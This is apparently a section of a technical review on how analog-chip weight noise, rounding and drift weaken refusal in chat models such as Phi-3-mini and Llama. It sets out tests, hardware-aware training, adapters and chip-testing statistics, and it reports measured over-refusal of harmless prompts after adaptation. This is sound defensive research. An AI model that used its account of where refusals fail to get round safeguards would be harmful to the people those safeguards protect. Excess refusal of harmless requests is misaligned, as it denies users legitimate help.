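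The paper also argues that the part of the activations that carries refusal is 100 to 1,000 times as vulnerable to rounding noise as the activations overall. This claim is less certain because it assumes that refusal uses only a few directions with unusually weak signals, and the assumed signal strength is the one that would explain the observed gap between refusal and perplexity. A single figure is also doubtful because the models differed, with Llama keeping its refusals while its perplexity rose.

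The damage can come from a very small part of the model. In Qwen2.5-7B, rounding only the first layer's cache to 3 bits turned 68.8% of refusals into compliance. In Mistral, no single layer had as large an effect, but each of 12 layers could cause losses of more than 10%.

On an analog chip, the keys and values would come from weight matrices stored in the memory array, and the output converters, which usually have 8 bits, would round them before they reached the cache. Qwen lost only 0.2% of its refusals when the cache was rounded to evenly spaced 8-bit levels, but it lost 7.1% and 30.3% with two 8-bit floating-point formats, whose levels are unevenly spaced. The converter's range matters as much as its number of bits, because doubling the range doubles the step between levels, which has the same effect as removing one bit. A converter with a range four times as wide as a layer needs would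 round that layer's keys and values about as coarsely as a 6-bit cache does, and Qwen had already collapsed at 6 bits. This could happen in the design that Büchel and colleagues assume, because it uses the same output range for every layer.

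## Refusal and reasoning under simulated analog noise

Büchel and colleagues ran what appears to be the only published test of refusal under noise that matches measurements of an analog chip. They simulated the chip by adding random errors to the weights of two small chat models, Phi-3-mini (about 4 billion weights) and Llama-3.2-1B. The errors followed the curve the team had fitted to the 64-core phase-change chip. They repeated the test with ten sets of errors, each representing one newly programmed chip.

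The prompts came from XSTest, which has 250 safe prompts and 200 harmful ones, such as a question about how to burn down a house. GPT-4 classified each reply as a full refusal, a partial refusal or full compliance. The numbers after ± are standard deviations across simulated chips.

| Model | Harmful prompts refused, no noise | Harmful prompts refused, noise | Harmless prompts refused, no noise | Harmless prompts refused, noise |
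|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-mini | 82.0% | 73.3% ± 6.7 | 18.4% | 11.4% ± 4.4 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 77.0% | 79.1% ± 8.7 | 8.0% | 11.4% ± 4.1 |

Phi's refusal rate on harmful prompts was on average 8.7 percentage points lower with noise. The uncertainty of this average over ten chips is about 6.7/√10 = 2.1 points, so the drop is unlikely to be due to chance. Llama's refusal rate rose by 2.1 points, which is less than the uncertainty of 2.7 points.

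Phi also refused fewer harmless prompts, so the gap between its refusal rates on harmful and harmless prompts fell only from 63.6 to 61.9 percentage points. Llama's gap fell from 69.0 to 67.7. Noise made Phi refuse less often overall, but not much worse at distinguishing harmful requests from harmless ones.

Gibberish is unlikely to explain Phi's result. Only full refusals of harmful prompts counted as refusals, while any reply to a harmless prompt that fell short of full compliance counted as one. Büchel and colleagues assume that GPT-4 labels a meaningless reply as a partial refusal, so gibberish would have lowered the refusal rate for harmful prompts and raised it for harmless ones, but both rates fell in Phi. Llama's extra refusals of harmless prompts, however, could partly be incomplete or meaningless answers.

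The noise probably pushed Phi's margins towards compliance on average. Phi refused 46 of the 250 harmless prompts without noise and about 29 with it. Errors that strengthened refusals as often as they weakened them are unlikely to explain this drop either, because in the margin model such errors flip a decision at most half the time. At least 35 of the 46 refusals would have to be near-ties, and almost none of the other 204 prompts could be close to a refusal. Phi's result gives some support to the idea that weight errors wear away safety training, but Llama showed no such push towards compliance.

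### Refusal compared with other abilities

The next table shows how much of each original score the two models kept under the same noise. IFEval tests whether a model follows checkable instructions, and MATH-500 is a harder mathematics test than GSM8K.

| Test | Phi-3-mini | Llama-3.2-1B |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful prompts refused | 89% | 103% |
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 91% | 77% |
| MMLU, after correcting for guessing | 86% | 45% |
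| Instruction following (IFEval) | 86% | 76% |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 73% | 49% |
| Harder mathematics (MATH-500) | 52% | 31% |

Refusal did not clearly fail first in either model. Phi's refusal declined about as much as its knowledge and instruction following, and far less than its mathematics. Llama lost half of its school mathematics ability but no measurable refusal. We would expect this order if refusing takes one decision and solving a mathematics problem takes a chain of thirty steps.

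But a developer could still find Phi's result unacceptable. The share of harmful prompts it failed to refuse rose by about half, from 18% to 27%, while it still scored 63% on MMLU and solved 58% of the GSM8K problems, so people might well want to use it. Refusal does not seem to fail before everything else in these two models, but Phi did lose some refusals while it was still useful.

Scoring only one answer per problem also understates what the noisy models can do. When Büchel and colleagues generated 256 answers to each MATH-500 problem and used a separate model to help choose among them, noisy Phi's score rose from 18.3% to 41.4%. Phi without weight noise scored 56.8% the same way, so the noisy version kept 73% of the noise-free score, compared with 52% when each answered once. Poor single answers therefore offer little protection if a chip's noise has also weakened refusal.

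### Differences between single chips

The average hides large differences between chips. If each prompt's outcome varied independently from chip to chip, the refusal rate on 200 prompts could have a standard deviation of at most

√(0.733 × 0.267 / 200) = 3.1 points

for Phi, and 2.9 points for Llama. The actual values were 6.7 and 8.7. Each chip's fixed errors thus seem to strengthen or weaken many refusals together, as the margin model allows. The rough estimate from Kaya's random errors, about 12 points for a larger Llama at this noise level, was of the same order.

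For Llama, the variation between chips matters more than the average. If refusal rates vary between chips as a Gaussian, about 8% of Llama chips would have a refusal rate on harmful prompts at least 10 points below the original model's, even though the average chip refuses slightly more. The standard deviation is estimated from only ten draws, so its true value could plausibly be anywhere from 6 to 16 points, which would put the share of such chips between 2% and 22%. For Phi, whose average chip refuses less than the original model, the same calculation gives about 42%.

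Ordinary performance tests would probably not find the weak chips. Llama's score varied between chips by only 1.9 points on MMLU, a knowledge test, and 1.7 points on GSM8K, a mathematics test. Its refusal rate on harmful requests could still differ by 15 points between two chips with nearly the same test scores.

### Models adapted to analog errors

Büchel and colleagues repeated the test on versions of both models given hardware-aware training (further training with simulated hardware errors). They also tested versions trained to tolerate 4-bit rounding.

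| Model and training | Harmful prompts refused, no noise | Harmful prompts refused, noise | Harmless prompts refused, no noise | Harmless prompts refused, noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi, hardware errors | 81.5% | 80.7% ± 2.5 | 16.0% | 16.5% ± 3.1 |
| Phi, rounding | 84.5% | 82.0% ± 3.3 | 19.2% | 17.2% ± 1.8 |
| Llama, hardware errors | 88.5% | 87.5% ± 2.4 | 16.4% | 16.7% ± 4.3 |
| Llama, rounding | 94.5% | 92.6% ± 2.1 | 29.6% | 30.7% ± 5.7 |

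After hardware-aware training, noise lowered the refusal rate on harmful prompts by only about 1 point in either model. The spread between chips also fell, to about 2.5 points. Independent changes in the responses to single prompts could explain a spread that small, so the weight errors no longer seem to change many refusals together.

Adaptation also improved mathematics under noise, but both models still lost more of their mathematics score than of their refusals. With noise, the adapted Phi solved 71.4% of the GSM8K problems, down from 76.2% without noise, and the adapted Llama solved 30.8%, down from 36.3%. Phi therefore kept 94% of its mathematics score and Llama kept 85%, while both kept 99% of their refusals.

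These tests included 8-bit converters at the inputs and outputs, so they were harder in one respect than the tests of the original models, which had only weight noise. On a complete chip, the original models would probably do worse than the first table suggests, though it is hard to say by how much.

Adaptation changed Llama's refusals more than the noise did. Even without noise, hardware-aware training raised its refusal of harmful prompts from 77.0% to 88.5% and doubled its refusal of harmless ones. The version trained for rounding refused almost a third of the harmless prompts. Büchel and colleagues say the adapted models became more careful. The gap between Llama's two refusal rates widened slightly after hardware-aware training, from 69.0 to 72.1 points, but narrowed to 64.9 after training for rounding.

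*ABNAT* (2026), a study of noise-tolerant training, found that a model trained only to match the original's outputs can give the same answers with different attention patterns. An adapted model could therefore match the original's score on XSTest but respond differently to other kinds of request.

### Stronger noise and harder prompts

XSTest's harmful prompts are short, plain requests, and Büchel and colleagues did not test jailbreak prompts. The same noise would probably change more decisions on jailbreak prompts, because models refuse many of them by only a small margin. With only 200 harmful prompts, the test could also miss a loss of refusals in one subject only.

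They measured refusal at only one noise level. For Phi's average score on nine other tests, they also scaled the chip's noise up:

| Noise | Original Phi | Phi after hardware-aware training |
|---|---|---|
| None | 70.0% | 68.7% |
| As measured on the chip | 62.9% | 66.3% |
| 1.5 times as large | 50.1% | 63.2% |
| Twice as large | 33.6% | 58.1% |

Random guessing would score about 24%. The original Phi is close to useless at twice the measured noise, so it hardly matters whether it still refuses. The adapted Phi is still fairly capable at that noise level, so someone might run it on a noisier chip. Hardware-aware training widens the range of noise in which a model is useful, but the refusal tests cover only the lower end of that range.

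The simulated noise may be slightly too strong for some designs, because the main tests scaled the weights layer by layer. When Büchel and colleagues instead split the matrices into blocks of 512 by 512 weights and scaled each block separately, the original Phi's average score rose by 1.8 points, while the adapted model's score barely changed.

### How reasoning breaks down

Wu and colleagues did not test refusal, but they measured other abilities at several noise levels. The table shows average scores for Qwen3-0.6B over five simulated runs. Noise is a percentage of the largest weight in each block, and every noisy run also included stuck cells.

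| Noise | Instruction following (IFEval) | Mathematics (MATH-500) | Science questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 57.1% | 51.5% | 27.0% |
| 0.5% | 56.8% | 49.6% | 24.3% |
| 1% | 53.6% | 40.5% | 23.7% |
| 1.5% | 49.1% | 27.3% | 20.2% |
| 2% | 39.8% | 11.4% | 14.7% |

At 1% noise, the model kept 94% of its instruction-following score but only 79% of its mathematics score. The stuck cells contributed little to this loss, since on their own, at the same rate, they lowered the mathematics score only to 47.5%.

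The science questions are multiple choice with four options, so random guessing would score 25%. Lost knowledge alone therefore cannot explain a score of 14.7%, and the model must often have failed to give a usable answer. Wu and colleagues found the same problem in mathematics when they had Claude 4.5 sort the errors caused by noise. Solutions with no final answer made up 5% of these errors at 0.5% noise, 13% at 1.5% and 52% at 2%. A model in this state would also struggle to complete a long harmful answer.

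Qwen3 can also write out its reasoning before it answers, which helped with mathematics up to 1% noise. At 2%, the model mostly left the reasoning section empty and repeated its concluding sentence. A developer who relied on written reasoning to help a model recognize harmful requests might lose that safeguard at a similar noise level.

The larger Qwen3-1.7B tolerated noise no better. At 2% noise, its mathematics score fell from 74.0% to 19.0% and its instruction-following score from 67.1% to 40.9%. The instruction-following score fell by a larger proportion than the 0.6B model's. Larger models evidently do not always tolerate noise better, although Chen and colleagues found wider basins in larger Qwen2.5 models.

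Comparing simulations by noise level alone can be misleading. Llama-3.2-1B kept 80% of its instruction-following score in Wu and colleagues' test and 76% in Büchel and colleagues', although the relative error was about 8% in the first and 22% in the second, by the earlier Gaussian calculation. Stuck cells, unusually large weights and different test settings may contribute to the mismatch.

Li and colleagues found much more severe damage in Llama-3.1-8B. With Gaussian noise of 6.7%, its score on HellaSwag, a test of everyday reasoning, fell from 78.9% to 29.5%, where guessing gives about 25%. On PIQA, a test of everyday physics where guessing gives 50%, it scored 50.4%. A model this damaged would perform poorly in general, not just on safety. Training small digital adapters raised its scores to 67.7% on HellaSwag and 69.6% on PIQA. Whether the model refuses harmful requests matters more after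 this retraining, because people could use it again.

### Which parts of a model and which inputs fail

Rahman and Qian simulated analog noise in one part of a model at a time to find which parts were most sensitive to it. Their main tests used models such as BERT and RoBERTa, which classify text or find answers in it rather than hold conversations. The matrices that compute attention's queries, keys and values were the most sensitive, while the feed-forward parts tolerated noise better.

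Scores fell most on tasks that depend on picking out exact words. RoBERTa lost 2 points on classifying the sentiment of film reviews but 6 on finding answers in a passage. If chat models behave the same way, noise could disrupt how they read a request more than how they act on it. That might affect refusal when the harmful part of a request is a small detail in a long text.

However, in Wu and colleagues' tests of a chat model, Qwen3-0.6B, reducing noise in the feed-forward parts helped more than reducing it in the attention parts. They reduced the noise in each part by averaging four noisy copies of it. This raised the mathematics score from 11.4% to 25.1% when applied to the attention parts and to 30.1% when applied to the feed-forward parts. The feed-forward parts contain more weights, which could account for the difference. Tests on BERT are therefore not enough reason to protect only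 the attention matrices of a chat model.

The studies agree more about how the effects of noise vary with depth. Rahman and Qian found that noise changed attention most in the last layers of RoBERTa, and *ABNAT* reports that these changes accumulate with depth. The last layers also receive errors from earlier layers, so larger changes there do not mean that they are the most vulnerable to noise. In Qwen, averaging two copies of the first seven layers raised the mathematics score to 17.7%, while doing the same for the last seven did not help.

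Rahman and Qian also tested Phi-3-mini and Llama-3.2-1B on ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions. Each model lost 2.6 points at medium noise and about 7 at twice that level. In Büchel and colleagues' simulation, Phi lost 2.1 points on these questions, but Llama lost 16.8. The two groups used different noise settings and block sizes, and only Büchel and colleagues put example questions in the prompt. Llama's refusal results could depend just as strongly on the simulator.

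Some inputs fail much more readily than others. Sharma, Ravikumar and colleagues (2026), in *Input Loss Curvature as a Predictor of Sample Vulnerability to Hardware-Noise*, studied image classifiers under simulated converter errors, weight noise and drift. For every image, they calculated

curvature = average of ‖∇L(x + hv) − ∇L(x)‖

where x is the image, L is the loss, ∇L is how the loss responds to small changes in the image, and v is a random pattern scaled by a small number h. High curvature means that this response itself changes sharply when the image changes slightly. They then counted the images that a classifier got right digitally but wrong with analog errors. On one common set of images, this happened to 1.3% of the tenth with the lowest curvature and 13.8% of the tenth with the highest.

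The high-curvature images were often blurred, partly hidden or otherwise unusual. If language models show a similar pattern, noise would mainly break refusals of oddly worded or ambiguous requests, and a test of typical requests would underestimate the damage. But text is not continuous like an image, and Sharma and colleagues did not test language models. Their measure is also much less useful when noise is very strong. Under such noise, one large classifier failed on 98% of the lowest-curvature images and 99% of the highest.

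### Months and years after programming

Drift adds to the damage as a chip ages. Büchel and colleagues simulated programming noise, read noise and drift together in Phi-3-mini and gave the model two multiple-choice tests. Arc-C contains difficult school science questions, and MedQA contains medical exam questions. Guessing scores about 27% on Arc-C and about 22% on MedQA. "Adapted" means after hardware-aware training.

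| Time since programming | Arc-C, original | Arc-C, adapted | MedQA, original | MedQA, adapted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No hardware errors | 84.6% | 84.5% | 52.9% | 49.7% |
| 1 minute | 82.4% | 83.4% | 43.5% | 45.9% |
| 1 day | 79.0% | 81.5% | 40.8% | 42.1% |
| 1 month | 72.7% | 76.8% | 35.8% | 38.0% |
| 1 year | 58.9% | 68.6% | 29.3% | 33.7% |

After a year, the original Phi kept 56% of its score above guessing on Arc-C and 24% on MedQA. The adapted model did better, but it also lost most of its MedQA score. The version trained for rounding did worst, with 49.4% on Arc-C and 23.3% on MedQA.

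Chips also became less alike with age. The standard deviation of the original Phi's Arc-C score rose from 0.6 points after a minute to 3.8 after a year. If refusal follows the same pattern, a test of a few new chips would be a poor guide to how much old chips differ from one another.

Smaller language-understanding models withstand drift much better, at least after adaptation. Li and colleagues simulated ten years of drift in MobileBERT, with global drift compensation. Its score for finding answers in a passage fell from 89.1 to 86.5 after one year and 85.4 after ten. BERT-Large, which has more than ten times as many weights, lost only about half a point in ten years. The losses also varied by task, with MobileBERT's score for judging whether sentences are grammatical falling from 46.0 to 37.3 and its accuracy on film reviews by only about a point. *VeRA+*, which simulates resistive memory,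 likewise reports that BERT largely kept its performance over ten years and that performance fell faster on harder tasks.

No published study appears to have measured refusal under conductance drift, but the margin model gives a rough estimate of the random part of the effect. By the earlier estimate, a year of drift raises the total relative error from 22% to 27%, which shrinks a margin of 2σ to 1.6σ and raises the chance of a flip from 2.3% to about 5%. Any consistent shift towards compliance, like the one that programming noise seems to have caused in Phi, would add to this.

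There also appears to be no published refusal test on a physical analog chip to compare with the simulations. The hybrid measurement by Feng and colleagues is the closest equivalent, but its on-chip results cover only mathematics and text prediction. They put the effective noise of their flash chips at 15% of each weight. At that level, Llama-3 8B kept 68% of its GSM8K score, while two models with 45 million and 125 million weights predicted text almost as well as before. They estimate that Llama could tolerate only about 3% noise before losing 2% of its mathematics score. The 68% is close to the 73% that Phi kept in Büchel and colleagues' simulation, which gives some reason to trust simulated losses in mathematics.

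## Ways to keep and check refusal on an analog chip

Engineers have several ways to protect a model's refusals on an analog chip, but most of the evidence for them is about accuracy rather than refusal. The table shows which kinds of error researchers have tested each one against.

| Method | Tests of refusal | Tests of accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Distillation under simulated noise | Chip noise (simulated) | Chip noise and drift (simulated) |
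| Digital adapters | None found | Chip noise and drift (simulated) |
| Zeroth-order refinement | Gaussian noise, rounding | Gaussian noise, rounding |
| Safety patching | Rounding | Rounding |
| Duplicated layers | None found | Chip noise (simulated) |
| Digital layers, rewriting, digital filters | None found for analog chips | None found for analog chips |

### Distillation under simulated noise

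Büchel and colleagues had each of their two chat models generate its own training text. They gave the model only the marker that opens a text, then sampled tokens according to its probabilities until they had 20 billion, less than 1% of what pretraining takes. They then trained a copy of the model by distillation, which teaches the copy to give every possible next token the same probability as the original does.

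During this training, the copy ran on a simulated chip with 8-bit converters. Its weights received random noise at every step, at 2% of the largest weight in each channel for Phi-3-mini and 3% for Llama-3.2-1B. After each update, the software also clipped the weights, cutting any too far from zero back to a limit. Limits of 2 to 3.5 standard deviations worked best.

Clipping helps because one unusually large weight makes its whole channel noisier. In the earlier example, a largest weight of 0.2 gave every weight in the channel an error of about 0.004, or 20% of a typical weight if the standard deviation is 0.02. If training keeps every weight within three standard deviations, the largest is 0.06 and the noise falls to 0.0012, or 6% of a typical weight. Clipping after every update, rather than once at the end, lets training adjust the other weights to make up for the lost outlier.

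The measured benefit was smaller than in this example. The signal-to-noise ratios that Büchel and colleagues report imply that the typical weight error fell from about 26% to 19% in Llama and from 25% to 21% in Phi. Phi's improvement would turn a refusal margin of 1σ into about 1.2σ and lower the chance of a flip from 16% to 11%. But noise lowered the original Phi's refusal rate on harmful prompts by 8.7 points and the adapted Phi's by less than 1 point, so the adapted model probably also became less sensitive to the remaining errors.

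In a shorter run on Phi, training with clipping but no noise raised average accuracy on the simulated chip from 62.9% to 65.4%, though some of that gain may come from the retraining itself rather than the clipping. Adding noise to the training gained another 0.5 points. But noise proportional to each weight's size added no robustness, which suggests that the small weights are the ones that need protection.

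The models kept refusing even though none of this training used safety data. One reason is that the copy starts from the chat model's weights, which already include the changes from safety training, and distillation penalizes the copy for departing from the original's predictions. Ordinary training on web text would teach the copy to predict that text instead. In a comparison on a billion tokens of web text, average accuracy was 67.0% with distillation and 58.9% without it. Text sampled from a chat model probably also contains some conversations and refusals, though Büchel and colleagues do not say how many.

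But a copy that matches the original on sampled text may still respond differently to harmful requests, and Llama did become more cautious after the adaptation. A developer could add harmful and harmless requests to the training text and train the copy to match the original's probabilities on those too. This would take little compute compared with the rest of the training, but Büchel and colleagues did not try it.

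Adapting Phi took 230 hours on 96 older GPUs, or about 22,000 GPU-hours. Llama took 90 hours on the same machines. A developer needs to do this only once per model, because the random noise in training prepares the model for any chip of the same type. This is still a lot of computing for a company that only wants to adapt an existing chat model.

The adaptation also works better if it starts early. Büchel and colleagues tested two versions of RoBERTa, a small language-understanding model, on a set of language tasks under chip noise. The version trained with simulated hardware errors in both pretraining and fine-tuning averaged 85.2%, while the version trained with them only in fine-tuning averaged 83.3%. So a developer who adds safety training at the end should not count on that stage alone to make the model robust. If the model has already been through hardware-aware training, the simulated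 errors and clipping should stay on during safety training, since ordinary updates could bring back the outliers.

### Adapters in digital memory

Li and colleagues leave the analog weights alone and correct for their errors with a small digital addition. They write the pretrained weights to the chip once. In simulation, they then train two narrow matrices, A and B, for each large matrix W, while random noise disturbs W. The finished A and B run on digital processors beside the memory arrays, so each layer computes

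y = x(W + E) + xAB

where E is the chip's weight error. For a matrix of 4,096 by 4,096 weights and a rank of 16, A and B together hold about 131,000 numbers, compared with almost 17 million in W. For all of Llama-3.1-8B, the adapters come to 0.52% of the model's size, or about 42 million numbers. Li and colleagues trained them on a single GPU with 80 gigabytes of memory.

With weight noise of 3%, Llama solved 38.0% of the GSM8K mathematics problems without the adapters and 70.7% with them. Only part of this gain came from repairing hardware damage, because the same training raised the digital model from 67.6% to 85.1%. The training used reinforcement learning, which rewards the better of several answers to the same question. This was not practical at 6.7% noise, because nearly all the answers were equally bad. Safety training that compares a model's own answers could fail in the same way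 on a very noisy chip, and would then have to start from written examples.

How much the adapters slow the chip depends on how closely the speeds of its digital and analog parts match. In simulations of MobileBERT, the adapters added as little as 4% to the time a layer takes, but with the fastest arrays and a larger matrix, the layer took 2.7 times as long as it did without adapters.

A developer could put the safety training in the adapters. Their rank is probably high enough, since Dhoka and colleagues restored refusals in damaged chat models with adapters of rank 16. The safety change S would then be exact on every chip and would not drift. But protecting S from noise solves only part of the problem, because noise larger than S does not erase it. The analog weights still have to recognize a harmful request, and if E disturbs that recognition, even exact adapters receive the wrong input.

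The better argument for adapters is that developers can train them with the noise present and replace them later. In one simulation, Li and colleagues reduced the converters from 8 bits to 6, and MobileBERT's reading-comprehension score after ten years of drift fell to 60.8. Retraining only the adapters raised it to 74.2. A developer could retrain adapters for refusal in the same way, even for a single chip whose refusals had weakened.

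Replaceable adapters also make it possible to remove refusals by accident. Li and colleagues ran eight tasks on one set of analog weights by switching between eight adapters. If the safety training were in one adapter, a customer who switched to another for translation or coding would unintentionally remove the refusals. It would be safer to write the full chat model, W₀ + S, to the analog memory and use the adapters only to strengthen it.

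### Safety training that tolerates errors

Other researchers change the safety training itself. Liu and colleagues first gave Llama-3-8B-Instruct 100 steps of ordinary safety training. They followed this with zeroth-order refinement, which adjusts weights by trying out random changes instead of calculating a gradient. In each step, the software draws a random pattern v, adds a small multiple β of it to the weights θ, subtracts the same amount from them, and compares the loss f on safety examples:

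g = v · [f(θ + βv) − f(θ − βv)] / 2β

It then moves the weights slightly against g. Because the method always computes the loss with disturbed weights, it favors weights that still make the model refuse when they are slightly wrong. Liu and colleagues refined only the layers where noise and rounding had increased the loss on safety examples the most. The table gives the attack success rate (ASR), measured with the HarmBench classifier.

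| Error in the running model | Original | After ordinary safety training | After refinement |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10.7% | 6.7% | 7.0% |
| Weight noise, σ = 2 | 16.7% | 12.0% | 10.7% |
| 4-bit weights | 21.0% | 9.0% | 9.0% |
| 4-bit weights and activations | 25.7% | 14.7% | 12.3% |

Most of the drop in ASR came from ordinary safety training. Under weight noise, which is the closest of these errors to an analog chip's, refinement lowered the ASR by another 1.3 points, or about 4 requests in 300. That could be chance, especially since the ASR rose slightly under the keyword judge, from 14.7% to 15.6%. In a version that refined all layers, the ASR under this noise did not change. Refinement helped most clearly with 4-bit weights and activations, where the ASR measured by Llama Guard fell from 25.0% to 17.7%.

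Refinement took about two and a half minutes, after 19 minutes of ordinary safety training, and needed a third of the memory. A chip maker could draw v from the measured noise of its own hardware, which might help more than plain Gaussian noise. However, Liu and colleagues did not measure refusal of harmless requests, so some of the improvement, particularly from the first stage, may be over-refusal.

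*Q-resafe* repairs a model after rounding. It uses the original model to help build a set of safety examples, then applies preference training to move the rounded model towards the original's behavior. It changes only the weights that matter most for safety, to preserve the model's other abilities. The paper reports that this restores safety to about its level before rounding.

The same paper shows how much the preparation of a model can weaken refusal. Llama-2-7B fulfilled 0.3% of harmful requests before rounding. When it was rounded to 4 bits with each of three methods that tuned the result on a few harmless conversations, it fulfilled between 17% and 42%, while its scores for general helpfulness declined only slightly. With a fourth method, AWQ, it also fulfilled 42%, but that test picked tokens with high randomness, and the original model already fulfilled 30% under that setting.

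Each analog chip would need its own patch, whereas a single patch works for every copy of a rounded model. The maker would have to measure each chip's behavior, calculate a patch and write it into the chip's memory, which would introduce new errors. Putting the patch in a digital adapter avoids those new errors.

Methods that suit rounding can also fail badly under noise. Büchel and colleagues tested SpinQuant, which rotates a model's vectors to remove outliers before rounding. Phi, rounded this way to 4-bit weights and run with the fixed input ranges of an analog chip, averaged 63.3% on nine tests. Adding the chip's noise lowered this to 28.7%. The same noise lowered the unrounded Phi only from 70.0% to 62.0%. A safety patch that works after rounding may therefore not work on an analog chip.

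### Digital layers, spare copies and rewriting

An engineer can also reduce the error in the layers where it does the most harm, for example by averaging several copies of each layer. In simulations by Wu and colleagues, this helped performance on mathematics more in the early layers than in the late ones. Averaging four copies halves the random noise but takes four times the memory. It does not reduce errors that all the copies share, such as average drift or rounding to the same 16 levels.

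Running a layer on a digital processor removes its weight errors entirely, but this uses up the energy savings quickly. Suppose analog layers use a twenty-seventh of the energy of digital ones, the best case that Chong and colleagues simulated. If 4 of Llama-3 8B's 32 layers are digital, the model uses

4/32 + (28/32)/27 = 0.157

of the energy of an all-digital model. The saving drops from a factor of 27 to a factor of about 6. To decide which layers deserve this, an engineer could use the method of Liu and colleagues and disturb one layer at a time with the chip's own kind of noise. The score should cover harmless requests too, or the choice may favor layers that merely make the model refuse more.

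Rewriting the weights can correct drift, but Li and colleagues describe it as slow and energy-intensive, and warn that errors can build up when a chip is reprogrammed repeatedly. Each rewrite also produces a new set of programming errors, which could weaken refusal. By the earlier estimate, about 8% of chips running the unadapted Llama-3.2-1B would refuse harmful prompts at least 10 percentage points less often than the original model. If an owner rewrites such a chip ten times, the chance that at least one of the ten versions is this weak is 1 − 0.92¹⁰, or 57%. Hardware-aware training makes such versions much rarer, but a chip still needs a new safety test after every rewrite.

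### A separate digital filter

A filter is a second model that reads the user's request, the reply or both, and blocks what it classifies as harmful. If it runs on a digital processor, its weights are the same in every device and do not change with age. The developer can therefore test the filter once for all devices, which is not possible for refusals that depend on analog weights.

If a chip fails to refuse 27% of harmful requests, as Phi did under noise, and the filter misses 10% of those, then 2.7% get through. The real share would be higher if both models tend to fail on the same oddly worded requests. A filter also reads its weights fewer times than a chat model. A digital chat model reads its weights about 500 times to write 500 tokens, but a filter can process a whole request or reply in one pass and then give its verdict in a few tokens.

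Filters have the same weaknesses as the judges in refusal studies. Kaya's content judge missed many harmful replies that were cut off when they had only begun to help. A filter that checks a reply while the user is reading it would have the same problem, and one that checks only the complete reply would make the user wait. Testers should measure refusal with the filter off as well as on, because a good filter could hide the failure of the chip's own refusals.

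### Testing one chip

Kaya's comparison of rounded models with their originals is a good pattern for testing a chip. Adapted to analog hardware, it has six steps:

1. Keep a digital copy of the exact weights that the chip is supposed to hold, and use it as the reference.
2. Give the chip and the reference the same prompts. These should include plain harmful requests, jailbreak prompts, harmless requests that resemble both, and some ordinary tasks to check coherence.
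3. Keep all other settings the same. Kaya even fixed the date that Llama's software inserts before each conversation.
4. Hide from the judges which version wrote each reply. Have people check all the pairs that the automatic judge labels differently, and a random sample of the rest.
5. Count the prompts on which only the chip complied (b) and those on which only the reference complied (c). For n prompts, the shift is (b − c)/n and the churn is (b + c)/n.
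6. Repeat the comparison with changes that should make no difference, to learn how much the results vary anyway.

For step 6, Kaya used an 8-bit digital copy, which changed up to a tenth of the labels but had little effect on the overall rate. With an analog chip, the tester should also compare two runs made in quick succession, which will differ because of read noise and other fast errors. The tester should also repeat some harmful requests many times, with the random token choice that users will get, because a model that usually refuses a request can still occasionally comply.

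If the model has had hardware-aware training, the tester should also compare the digital reference with the original chat model. Otherwise the tester would miss any changes caused by that training, such as Llama's extra refusals of harmless prompts.

The exact McNemar test uses only the prompts whose outcome differs between the chip and the reference. If the chip's errors had no net effect, each of those prompts would be equally likely to have changed in either direction, like a coin toss. Suppose that out of 600 harmful prompts, the chip alone complied with 60 and the reference alone complied with 30. Ninety coin tosses would split at least this unevenly about 0.2% of the time, so the 5-point rise in compliance is unlikely to be chance.

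### How many prompts a test needs

Let d be the expected churn and s the smallest shift that the test should detect. For a significance level of 5% and a power of 80%, meaning that the test would detect a real shift of size s four times out of five, the standard approximation is

n = (1.96 · √d + 0.84 · √(d − s²))² / s²

With a churn of 15% and a shift of 5 points, this gives (0.759 + 0.323)² / 0.0025, or about 470 prompts. The table shows how the number of prompts depends on churn and shift.

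| Churn | Shift to detect | Paired prompts |
|---|---|---|
| 8% | 5 points | 250 |
| 15% | 5 points | 470 |
| 25% | 5 points | 780 |
| 15% | 3 points | 1,310 |
| 15% | 10 points | 115 |

The tester can estimate the churn from a small trial run. The tester needs a full set of harmful requests and a full set of harmless ones, because a shift in one does not reveal a shift in the other. XSTest has only 200 harmful prompts, so at a churn of 15% it can reliably detect only shifts of about 7.6 points or more.

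A chip should not pass just because the test found no significant difference, since a small test can miss a real one. Kaya calls two versions equivalent only if the 90% interval for the shift is entirely between −5 and +5 points. For a chip with no true shift and a churn of 15%, a test would need about 515 prompts to have an 80% chance of meeting this standard.

Repeated testing also raises the number of prompts needed. A tester who runs ten independent tests at the 5% level has a 40% chance of at least one false alarm. Lowering the level to 0.5% for each test corrects for this, but detecting a 5-point shift then takes about 800 prompts.

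### Can a few chips stand for all of them?

Testing one chip with more prompts gives a more exact result for that chip but no information about other chips. If every chip in a random sample passes, the table shows how high the share of failing chips in the whole production could still be, at 95% confidence.

| Chips tested, all passing | Failing share could be up to |
|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 30 | 10% |
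| 59 | 5% |
| 299 | 1% |

Testing 299 chips with 470 harmful prompts each produces about 140,000 replies. A manufacturer could manage that many, though it is a lot for an academic study. Prasad and Pal collected more, 322,000.

A manufacturer can draw a stronger conclusion from a small sample by assuming that refusal rates follow a Gaussian distribution across chips. On ten simulated chips, the adapted Phi refused 80.7% of harmful prompts on average, with a standard deviation of 2.5 points. Statistical tables give a factor of 3.98 for ten samples, so the manufacturer could be 95% confident that 99% of chips refuse at least 80.7 − 3.98 × 2.5, or about 71%. The same calculation gives 47% for the original Phi. The adapted model's result is 24 points higher, about 17 of them because its refusal rate varies less between chips and about 7 because its average is higher.

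The Gaussian assumption is weakest for the worst chips, which matter most here. A manufacturing fault could give one batch many stuck cells, and no sample from other batches would show it. The sample should therefore include chips from different batches, tested at different operating temperatures. To extend the sample, a developer can simulate thousands of random error patterns on GPUs before any chip exists, then check the simulated spread against physical chips.

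Refusal may also change as a chip ages. Drift follows a power law, so each tenfold increase in time changes the weights by roughly the same proportion. It is therefore sensible to test the same chips after a minute, an hour, a day, a month and a year, the times at which Büchel and colleagues simulated accuracy. Some prompts should be new each time, in case someone has tuned the adapters to the old ones.

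Testing a sample of chips this way can support a decision to sell that type of chip, but it cannot rule out a few bad ones. To find those, each chip needs its own short test at the factory and after every rewrite of its weights. The best prompts for this test are ones the digital reference model refuses by a small margin, since those refusals usually fail first. A test of fifty such prompts would identify chips that fail unusually often and need the full test, though it would not measure a chip's overall refusal rate.
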